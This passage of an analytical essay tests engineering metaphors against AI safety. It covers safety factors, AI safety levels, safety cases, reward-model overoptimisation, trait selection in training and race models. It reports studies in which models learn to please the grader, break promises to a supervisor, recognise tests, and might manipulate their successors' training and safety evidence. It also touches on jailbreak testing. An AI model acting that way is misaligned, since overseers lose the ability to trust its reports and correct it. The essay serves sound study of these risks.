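This evidence is enough to reject independence as a default assumption, but it does not supply a joint failure rate to use instead. Defence in depth is therefore useful to AI developers as a prompt to test safeguards together. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of AI safeguards without such a test is assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

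### Safety factors

A safety factor is the load at which a part fails divided by the largest load it should ever carry. If a cable breaks at 50 kilonewtons and will carry at most 10, its safety factor is 5. Aircraft designers generally use a factor of 1.5. The spare strength allows for flaws in the material and errors in the estimates. Designers can choose a sensible factor only because they know roughly how much strengths and loads vary.

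Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set out in 2023 how the company would manage catastrophic risks, included a similar margin, a sixfold buffer for scaling between the models the company had tested and a dangerous capability. A year later, Anthropic dropped the number from the policy. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques.

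The buffer used the scale of training to measure the distance to a capability, but nobody could reliably say how much scaling a particular capability would take. A cable's safety factor avoids this problem because it is a ratio of two forces. Developers also improve models after the initial training, and Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of progress comes from this work. Such improvements could use up a buffer without any increase in the scale of the initial training.

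An engineer can also break a spare cable to find its strength, but the direct way to check a sixfold buffer is to train the larger model, which is the step the buffer was supposed to make safe.

In 2024, Anthropic thought the lack of a measured buffer posed little risk, because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Without a measurable quantity and a law governing it, a claim that a model has a "safety margin" shows only that someone thinks the danger is some way off.

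### Biosafety levels and AI safety levels

Biologists use four biosafety levels to specify how a laboratory must protect its staff and surroundings. Harmless strains of *E. coli* need only level 1, while Ebola virus needs level 4, where staff handle the virus in sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. Biologists choose the precautions based on what they know about how each organism infects people. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, for instance, so laboratories that grow its bacterium control the airflow.

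Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on this system. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the 2023 policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic has since moved away from the biological model, as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records. In March 2025, the company dropped its commitment to define tests for each new level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In the current version, in force since July 2026, Anthropic no longer prescribes a fixed list of controls for each future level, an approach it found "overly rigid". It instead asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe.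 The company still uses "ASL-3" to name a set of existing protections.

An earlier change brought the levels closer to biology. Anthropic had applied them to both models and safeguards, but in October 2024 it restricted them to safeguards. Biologists likewise use biosafety levels for laboratories and put organisms into separate risk groups. The current policy still matches protections to routes of harm, which is useful. Anthropic relies on classifiers and security for the weights to guard against help with biological weapons, but more on monitoring and restricted access to guard against sabotage by its own models.

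OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels: High capability can amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability can open unprecedented new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

A biologist usually knows which organism is in a vial before opening it, whereas OpenAI had to build its Astra model to find out what it could do. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the previous few days had left it unable to rule out Critical capability. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security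 flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The rules for developing a Critical model therefore came into play after the model already existed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework itself.

Biologists also meet new organisms, and they can assign one a provisional biosafety level partly from experience with its relatives, as they did with the virus that causes COVID-19. But an AI model can differ a great deal from its immediate predecessor, as Claude Mythos 5.1 did from Mythos 5 in Anthropic's sandbox tests. That change was for the better, but a change could as easily be for the worse, and a developer who had based precautions on the earlier model would then have taken too few.

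The word "level" may also lead readers to expect a fixed obligation. A laboratory without level 4 facilities is not allowed to grow Ebola, even if a rival does so carelessly. Unlike that rule, Anthropic's current commitments to delay development depend partly on what its competitors do. It promises to delay as needed if it has a significant lead, or if every competitor with a similarly capable model has strong protections that Anthropic has yet to match. Anthropic says that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace, which may be a good reason to make the commitments conditional.

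### Guardrails

Engineers test highway guardrails by driving vehicles into them. In a standard American test, a pickup truck of about 2,270 kilograms hits the barrier at 100 kilometres an hour and an angle of 25 degrees. A rail that passes should hold similar vehicles in similar crashes, but that is no reason to expect it to stop a loaded lorry at the same speed.

AI developers usually use "guardrails" to mean the filters that block harmful requests and answers. Politicians use the word for almost any rule about AI, and in that sense it may not refer to anything testable. Filters can be tested, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a serious effort to test them. The company had been paying outsiders to find jailbreaks, and wanted an internal method that found at least as many concerning ones as hundreds of these participants combined. It built an automated system and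 compared it with the bounty programmes it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. In October it said it had met the goal.

This comparison measures how well Anthropic looks for holes in its filters, which helps it fix them. It does not give the share of future attacks that the filters will stop, because the attacks will change. Someone attempting a jailbreak may have spent weeks looking for a weakness, unlike a driver who skids into a guardrail. Anthropic therefore declines to give guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". A guardrail also costs little once it is in place, whereas Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Dung and Mai call such costs a safety tax, and point out that a higher tax gives developers more reason to avoid it.

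### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify the hazards and show how it controls each one, and the regulator can reject the argument. The method works only if the list of hazards is reasonably complete and the evidence comes from conditions like those the system will run in.

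OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any developer continues a reinforcement learning run on one of the most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such cases can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

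Anthropic's August *Risk Report* already has much of this form. Its analysis of misaligned models, whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions, sets out eight numbered claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that pervades its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. From each line alone, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

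Combining four moderate pieces of evidence into a strong conclusion can be sound, but this depends on how independent they are, as it does when multiplying the failure rates of safeguards. The same report warns that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the assessment of the current models is less reliable, and the experience with earlier models may be too. The layout of a safety case makes this weakness easier to see, which is a good reason to use it even when the evidence falls short of engineering standards.

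A safety case can also omit a hazard. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific threats that it can name and measure. Anthropic includes a claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, which at least gives critics something definite to dispute.

### Whether AI safety is a branch of engineering

Some researchers think AI safety should become part of safety engineering rather than just borrow these tools. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this the Engineering Conception and reject it. They accept that much of the field is already engineering, such as making models robust to unusual inputs. But other work, including proposals for regulation and theoretical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power, does not use engineering methods. They argue that if engineering defined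 the field, funders and governments would neglect such work even where it could prevent more harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would instead count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety.

Their argument is about where to draw the boundary of a field, and a reader can accept it and still use safety factors or safety cases. They challenge the metaphors more directly when they write that harms from autonomous, agentic AI have no analogue "in traditional safety engineering".

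Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that AI developers have borrowed too little from engineering. Dobbe draws on system safety, a discipline associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson. It treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, procedures and management. A system can therefore be unsafe even if its components are reliable, as when an accurate face-recognition system helps its owner persecute people. Safety also doesn't require perfect components. Pilots can fly safely with weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because they receive updates and train for sudden changes. On this view, adding filters to a finished model may make it more reliable, but developers cannot show that it is safe without considering who will use it and how.

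The Swiss cheese model lost part of its original scope when it was applied to AI. Reason traced many of the holes to earlier decisions by managers, designers and the people who write procedures. Dung and Mai's layers are all technical methods, and they say they set aside the social side of safety to keep the analysis focused. Yet the open internet connection at Irregular was the kind of organisational hole Reason had in mind.

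Dobbe's view explains those incidents well. Anthropic's reruns partly support it, since an explicit operator instruction stopped Claude Opus 4.7's attacks without any change to the model. But Mythos 5 responded less well to clearer cues, so a developer also has to know how a particular model tends to behave. Dobbe goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, because nobody can specify all its uses in advance. That seems too strong, since a developer can still reduce risks that arise in many settings. But it is a fair objection to certifying a model as safe without saying for which uses.

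Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that ordinary engineering offers little help with a component that might interfere with its own inspection. A cable cannot alter the results of its strength test, but Anthropic warns that AI systems used inside AI companies may be able to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about their safety. The closest precedent is probably the dishonest employee, and Anthropic plans to search its development records for concerning behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". Banks guard against dishonest employees by requiring two people to approve a large payment. This works because the two are unlikely to be corrupt in the same way at the same time, so it would give much less protection if both approvers were copies of one model.

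## Pressure: optimisation, selection and competition

In physics, pressure is a force divided by the area it acts on. Air at sea level exerts about 101,000 newtons on every square metre, so each face of a sheet of A4 paper bears a force equal to the weight of about 640 kilograms. The sheet stays still because the pressure at any point in still air is equal in all directions, so the forces on the two faces cancel. Pressure moves an object only when it is greater on one side than on another. The force doesn't depend on what produces the pressure, so steam at ten atmospheres pushes on a boiler wall as hard as compressed air at ten atmospheres.

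Writers on AI use "pressure" for three quantities other than the physical one. Optimisation pressure is how hard a training or search process pushes a system towards a high score. Selection pressure is the rate at which a process makes some traits more common because of their effects. Competitive pressure is the incentive that rivals give a company to move faster, perhaps by taking fewer precautions. None of these is a force per unit area, and all three have a direction, unlike physical pressure at a point.

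### Optimisation pressure in nats

Researchers often measure optimisation pressure by KL divergence, which is how far training or search has moved a model's distribution of answers from where it started. For each possible answer, they divide the new probability by the old one and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities, and its unit is the nat. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. If a model used to answer "yes" half the time and now always does, it is ln(1 ÷ 0.5), or 0.69 nats.

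The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers, score them all and keep the best. The KL divergence of this method from the original model is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, provided no two answers tie. If we rank every answer the model could give from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, a single answer is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n lands at rank u with probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n answers could be the best and the other n − 1 must all fall below it. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best-of-n answers gives the formula.

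| Answers to choose from | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

Each further nat takes nearly three times as many answers, so this method soon becomes expensive.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this measure to study how far a flawed score can be optimised before it stops being a useful guide. They used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now several generations old, but later researchers have built on their results. Developers often score answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and called its output the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons that the large one had labelled,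 optimised answers against the small ones, and tracked how the gold score changed.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the small model's score kept rising. This is Goodhart's law, by which a measure that people turn into a target tends to stop tracking what they wanted to measure. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed one curve when they picked the best of n answers and another when they used reinforcement learning:

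- Best of n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score improves at the start, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. For best of n, the score peaks at d = α/2β and the gain is gone at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 at 6.25 nats. It falls to 0.8 at 16 nats, the same as at 1 nat, and returns to zero at 25 nats. For reinforcement learning the loss is slower, and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

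Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. They also found that α and β changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model, which let them predict the peak for a size they had not tried. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence whether the model producing the answers had 1.2 billion weights or 6 billion, so the larger model didn't exploit the score any sooner.

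For a single method in this setting, all four questions have answers. The quantity is KL divergence, the law is a fitted curve, the range is the one tested, and a gold score off the curve would refute the law. But Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best of n for the same improvement, and also for the same damage. A model can change a lot in ways that affect neither score, which increases the KL divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect while adding very little.

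This is a major difference between optimisation and pressure in a boiler. An engineer can use a gauge reading of ten atmospheres without knowing what produced the pressure, but a developer who measures a divergence of 6 nats needs to know which method produced it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead of the divergence, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak.

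### How often, and how badly, a score fails

Goodhart's law doesn't specify how common the effect is, so Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They built thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, and gave each a true reward and an imperfect proxy. They measured optimisation pressure on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how strongly the training procedure favours random behaviour over high reward, rather than by KL divergence. As they raised the pressure, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, and didn't fall in the rest. That share depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled, so it is not an estimate for language models, but it is evidence against the idea that a flawed score always becomes harmful under enough pressure.

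Karwowski and colleagues also explain the fall geometrically. Every way of behaving in such a world corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and a reward corresponds to a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it meets a face of the solid, and then along the faces to a corner. If the proxy and the true reward point in nearly the same direction, that corner is good by both standards. If the angle between them exceeds a critical value, the path turns towards a different corner, and the true reward falls along the last stretch. Given an upper limit on this angle, Karwowski and colleagues can calculate when to stop training so that the true reward never falls.

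The outcome also depends on the kind of error in the score. In the mildest case, the score is the true value plus independent, bell-shaped noise. If the noise varies as much as the true value does, half of any gain in the score is real and half is luck. The true value still improves as long as the score does. As Gao and colleagues point out, such noise cannot explain a falling gold score.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the effect of optimising a flawed score depends on how rare extreme errors are. Extreme errors are vanishingly rare when the distribution is light-tailed, like a bell curve. They are more likely when it is heavy-tailed, because their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose a nonsensical answer scores a million by mistake, and a model gives such an answer once in a trillion times. If training raises that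 to once in 100,000, the average score rises by 10. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.00015 nats, less than a thousandth of the divergence produced by picking the better of two answers. Nearly all the other answers are unchanged, so the model is no better at the intended goal.

During training, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score for KL divergence from the starting model, hoping to keep the new model from exploiting errors in the score. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. However low the permitted divergence, some model within the limit has an arbitrarily high score but is no more useful than the original. KL divergence therefore can't be read like a boiler's pressure gauge, because no reading is low enough to guarantee safety. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness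 has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty makes the model more useful without limit.

Whether a reward model's errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed is an empirical matter. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Using the best text they found in 1 per cent of answers would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues expect that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed. Their theorem about light tails also relies on error being independent of the goal, which they doubt holds in practice. The theorem about heavy tails proves only that useless high-scoring models exist, and training may not find them.

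| How the score errs | Effect of more optimisation on the goal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the goal, with light tails | It helps, though by less than the score suggests | Proof; the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed |
| With much heavier tails than the goal | In the end it does nothing | Proof only |
| At the goal's expense once the score is high | It helps, then harms | Gao and colleagues' curves and about a fifth of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments |

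*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses results like these to argue for a principled limit on optimisation, for example by stopping training early to leave a safety margin. It relies on mathematical work by Majka and El-Mhamdi, who distinguish three regimes. Optimising the proxy still serves the goal in the benign regime, becomes useless in the weak one, and does harm in the strong one. The regime depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. The paper argues that nobody can write down the goal for a general-purpose system, so nobody can measure which tail is heavier or find the breaking point in advance. It considers the strong regime a plausible default.

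Their premise that the regime is unknown is sound. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had built a gold score to compare with, and a developer whose gold standard is human judgement has to pay for each judgement. But Maier and colleagues infer, rather than measure, that the unknown regime is harmful. They argue that a proxy leaves many things unconstrained, so the error has many ways to grow. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how heavy the error's tail is. A limit on optimisation would also need a unit. The same cap in nats would allow very different amounts of damage depending on the training method, and if the errors were heavy-tailed it would not prevent the damage at all. Like Anthropic's sixfold buffer, it would be a safety margin set without knowing where the breaking point is.

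### How a trait spreads in training

A KL divergence is a single number for the whole model, so it doesn't show which behaviours have become more common. That is usually what people worried about deception or flattery want to know. Biologists have an exact account of how traits become more common. When animals with a trait leave more offspring, the trait spreads at a rate that depends on the size of the advantage and on how common the trait already is.

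Suppose 1 per cent of a model's attempts at its training tasks show some trait, and each round of training makes those attempts 10 per cent more likely relative to the others. The ratio of attempts with the trait to attempts without it starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 each round. After 50 rounds it is about 117 to 99, because 1.1⁵⁰ is about 117.

| Rounds of training | Share with the trait, starting from 1% | Share starting from 0% |
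|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% |
| 25 | 10% | 0% |
| 50 | 54% | 0% |
| 75 | 93% | 0% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% |

The advantage is the same in every round, but the trait's share rises by only a tenth of a percentage point in the first round and by about 2.4 points in a round when half the attempts show it. Someone who looked only at rounds 25 and 75 might think something abrupt had happened in between. A trait that no attempt shows stays at zero under any pressure, because selection can only act on traits that already occur. In a real language model, every text has at least a tiny probability, but a rare behaviour may never appear in practice. A behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a run of 100,000.

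In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the general form of this calculation, an equation George Price published for evolution in 1970, and show that it holds exactly for reinforcement learning. For any trait that can be measured from a model's output, the change in its average level equals the covariance between how much of the trait an output shows and the factor by which training has multiplied that output's probability. The average level rises if outputs that show more of the trait tend to gain probability, whether or not the trait earned the reward. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that rises without earning the reward a hitchhiker.

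In the main test, a small language model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt mentioned that someone had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, not on whether it followed the suggestion. When the suggestions were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, the model learnt to ignore them. When they were right 50 per cent of the time, one of three runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion, as did two of three runs at 75 per cent and two of three at 90 per cent. Without suggestions, the same model learnt to answer 99 per cent of the questions correctly. The covariances, added up over the run, matched the measured change in deference to within 0.016 on average.

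The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the equation is an identity. It holds for any change in any set of probabilities, and using it requires the model's probabilities after the training step as well as before. Soubki and colleagues describe it as accounting, not forecasting. No observation about training could refute it, although a poor sample could give a poor estimate. Like the rule for resistors, it is a law shared by source and target, but it cannot be used to predict anything until someone adds a claim about which traits will go along with reward, and that claim can be wrong. The runs at 50 per cent differed from one another under identical rewards, presumably because of chance early in training, so no one could have predicted the outcome from the reward alone.

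Traits can arise in ways other than the selection of outputs. Soubki and colleagues cite experiments in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produced broader kinds that were not part of the task. They mention a similar case in animal breeding, in which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev selected foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

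Selection can also act on whole copies of a model instead of single answers. In everyday examples from *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a training loop carries the copies that earned a reward into the next round and drops the rest, a customer gives the next job to the copy that finished the last one, and a platform cuts off a copy that broke a rule. The outcome depends on how often each action earns a reward in each situation. In a sandbox where an automated scorer checks only whether the task is finished, finishing earns a reward every time, even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

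### Learning to please the grader

The behavioural selection model applies the same reasoning to an AI system's motives. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, builds on the model and quotes its definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the system that influences its actions. Training rewards actions, so a pattern gains influence if the actions it leads to earn reward. To predict which patterns will prevail, one traces what each would do in training and how that would affect its influence.

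Several different motives can earn equally high reward in training. A system might want reward itself, behave well so that its developers release it to pursue a long-term aim, or have a patchwork of narrow habits that happen to suit its training tasks. A system that wants what its developers want does slightly worse whenever the score is flawed, because it doesn't exploit the flaw. Selection for reward doesn't favour any one of the successful motives over the others, so which one emerges depends on other things, including which patterns the system had before reinforcement learning began and which are simplest to represent. This reasoning also assumes that the system's motives are regular enough to compare in this way, which may not hold for much more complicated motives.

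*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to distinguish two of these motives, wanting to please the grader (the automated procedure that scores the model's work) and wanting to do what the developers intend. The two motives produce identical behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In terms of the worked example above, the advantage of one over the other is then zero, so neither spreads at the other's expense. The researchers distinguished them by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, trained a second copy on the reverse, and compared how the two behaved.

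They applied this to saved versions from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, a run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
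|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it thought the grader wanted honesty, so a test of honesty alone could have made it look like the better model. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or an invented EU law, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

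This is fairly strong evidence that pleasing the grader became more common in that run. But the increase was clear on only two of the four main sets of programming tasks and mixed on the other two, and all the versions come from a single run of an older model. The researchers had also checked the method on models they had trained to favour a known party. It mostly identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still appeared to favour the grader in three of four tests.

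Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, for explaining why such a trait would spread when nobody rewards it directly. The framework is meant to quantify the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as trying to please the grader.

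Varied training tasks would favour general habits over narrow tricks. Suppose a trick that works in one kind of task and a general habit of pleasing the grader (reward-seeking) both have a 10 per cent advantage wherever they apply. If all 100 rounds of training use that kind of task, both multiply their odds by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, the trick applies in only ten rounds and multiplies its odds by 2.6, while the general habit still applies in all 100. *Physics of RL* uses a similar toy model and finds that, with enough variety, reward-seeking dominates by the end even if it is very rare at the start.

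A developer can also influence a trait's starting share. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", and the table of rounds shows the same effect on a small scale, since a trait must be present before training can reinforce it. Making an unwanted trait ten times rarer before reinforcement learning starts delays its spread, but only by about 24 rounds if the trait has a 10 per cent advantage. Removing the advantage works better. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output shows the unwanted trait. But the penalty applies only to what the detector picks up, so it would also give an advantage to forms of the trait that the detector misses.

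The term "selection pressure", borrowed from biology, is therefore useful here. It refers to a trait's relative advantage per round, which researchers can measure and use in calculations like these. The term misleads when writers speak of selection pressure for deception, for example, as though that settled how much deception there will be. Selection makes deception more common only if systems vary in how deceptive they are and the more deceptive ones have an advantage. A writer who specifies neither the variation nor the advantage has said only that deception might be advantageous.

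### A race between developers

Competitive pressure has no generally accepted measure, but economists could measure it by how much a little more effort raises a company's chance of winning if its rivals' efforts stay the same. The pressure is close to zero if luck decides the winner, or if one company is so far ahead that effort makes no difference. It can be very high when two companies are evenly matched.

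*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If the AI is not safe, it causes a disaster for everyone. The model also includes the teams' enmity, e. At e = 0, a team is as pleased by a rival's safe victory as by its own, and at e = 1, it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

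If two teams know each other's capabilities, one is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2. If it chose a higher level, the other team could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent, although both teams would rather avoid one. With less enmity, the team behind is less willing to win by being reckless. If the leader's safety level is s, its lead is Δ and enmity is e, the follower must lower its safety level to s − Δ to win, and it prefers to lose if (1 − e) × s is larger than s − Δ. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2, that is 0.4 at e = 0.5, and at e = 0.2 the leader can be completely safe.

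More teams make the race more dangerous, because the gap between the best two tends to be smaller. More surprisingly, information also makes it more dangerous. The following figures are for maximum enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability, including their own | Chance of disaster if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|
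| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

If a team doesn't know where it stands, each extra precaution only slightly lowers its chance of winning, but a leader that knows exactly where its rival stands also knows that it will lose for certain if its safety exceeds its lead.

The model gives "competitive pressure" a definite meaning, which it usually lacks. It doesn't put a number on that pressure, because nobody has measured the enmity between real AI companies or how much their precautions slow them down. It also assumes that a single winner takes everything and that precautions only slow companies down. Competition can favour safety where customers suffer from a faulty product and will pay for a better one, but the worry about AI is that much of the harm would fall on people who are not customers.

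### Choosing and bargaining under pressure

Unlike gas molecules, companies under pressure can choose how to respond, and can agree with each other to slow down. Saying that competitive pressure forced a company to release a model early describes a decision as a mechanical effect and leaves out whoever made it. The physical picture also leaves out negotiation. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, a newsletter essay hostile to the leading AI companies, reports that these companies have advocated a coordinated slowdown, which would need a degree of collusion that would normally be improper. Anthropic has also promised to delay when it has a significant lead, and the leader in the race model does much the same when it spends its lead on safety.

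The best reply is that incentives can constrain people who are free to choose. Both teams in the race model choose freely, yet the outcome is an 80 per cent chance of disaster, because neither can do better by changing only its own choice. The incentive to cut safety remains even if the teams promise each other complete safety. With the lead still at 0.2 and enmity at its maximum, the team behind can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. Breaking its promise gives it nearly an 80 per cent chance of a safe victory, while keeping it means losing, which the team regards as no better than a disaster.

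This reply is correct about the model and probably applies to some real decisions. But it supports a narrower claim than the word "pressure" suggests, because the incentives come from payoffs, which people can change. If the leader credibly offered its rival a large enough share of the benefits to lower enmity to 0.2, complete safety would be stable without any further promise. Complete safety would also be stable with enmity at its maximum if inspectors could detect the cut from 1 to 0.8 and the penalty for it exceeded the gain from winning.

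## Phase transitions

A trait with a steady advantage can go from rare to dominant within a few dozen rounds of training, even though the process itself doesn't change. Writers on AI often call such a rise a phase transition, the physics term for changes such as water boiling or a heated magnet losing its magnetism. The term has an exact definition in physics, and a curve can look very sudden without meeting it.

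### What physicists mean by the term

Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities. The control parameter is what an experimenter varies, such as temperature. The order parameter is a quantity whose value differs between the phases. For boiling water it is density, since liquid water at 100°C is about 1,600 times as dense as steam. For iron it is magnetisation, which measures how closely the atoms' magnetic directions line up.

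In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, and both phases can exist side by side, as water and steam do in a kettle. These transitions often show hysteresis, meaning the state depends on how the system got there. Clean water can stay liquid well below 0°C if nothing starts it freezing, but once frozen, it doesn't melt until it warms to 0°C.

In a continuous transition, the order parameter doesn't jump, but it still starts or stops being zero at a definite point. As iron warms, its magnetisation falls faster and faster until it reaches zero at about 770°C. Near that temperature, larger and larger groups of atoms flip together, so the magnetisation fluctuates more.

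Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system can have a phase transition. To calculate the magnetisation of a finite block, physicists add up contributions from every possible arrangement of its atoms. Each contribution varies smoothly with temperature, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth. Magnetisation changes more steeply with temperature in larger blocks, but the change becomes abrupt only in the limit of infinite size. A litre of water has more than 10²⁵ molecules, so for practical purposes its boiling is abrupt.

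Coin tosses show how a transition can become more abrupt as a system grows. Suppose every coin in a set has the same chance of landing heads, and we want to know the probability that most of them do.

| Number of coins | Chance of a majority if each coin lands heads 49% of the time | 50% of the time | 51% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 42% | 50% | 58% |
| 10,001 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| 1,000,001 | Almost 0% | 50% | Almost 100% |

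The curves for the three sizes cross at 50 per cent, and the change around that point sharpens as the number of coins grows. This effect is much simpler than magnetism because coins, unlike the atoms in a magnet, don't influence one another. But it shows why one curve is not enough. With 101 coins, the chance of a majority of heads rises from 2 to 98 per cent as each coin's chance of heads goes from 40 to 60 per cent. That curve looks steep, but it doesn't show what would happen with a million coins.

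Physicists call a change that stays gradual at every system size a smooth crossover. Glass, for example, softens over a range of temperatures that is the same for a large pane as for a small one.

### Finite-size scaling

To tell a phase transition from a smooth crossover, physicists measure the order parameter in systems of several sizes and make three checks:

1. The change gets steeper in larger systems.
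2. Curves for different sizes cross at the same value of the control parameter.
3. The fluctuations peak near that value, and the peak keeps growing with size instead of levelling off.

This procedure is called finite-size scaling. Physicists ask whether the transition is first-order or continuous only if the system passes all three steps.

For the second check, physicists usually plot the Binder cumulant, U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²), where m is the order parameter and the angle brackets mean an average over many measurements. Doubling every m leaves U unchanged, so U depends on the shape of the distribution of m, not its scale. At a critical point, this shape is the same for systems of every size, so their U curves meet there.

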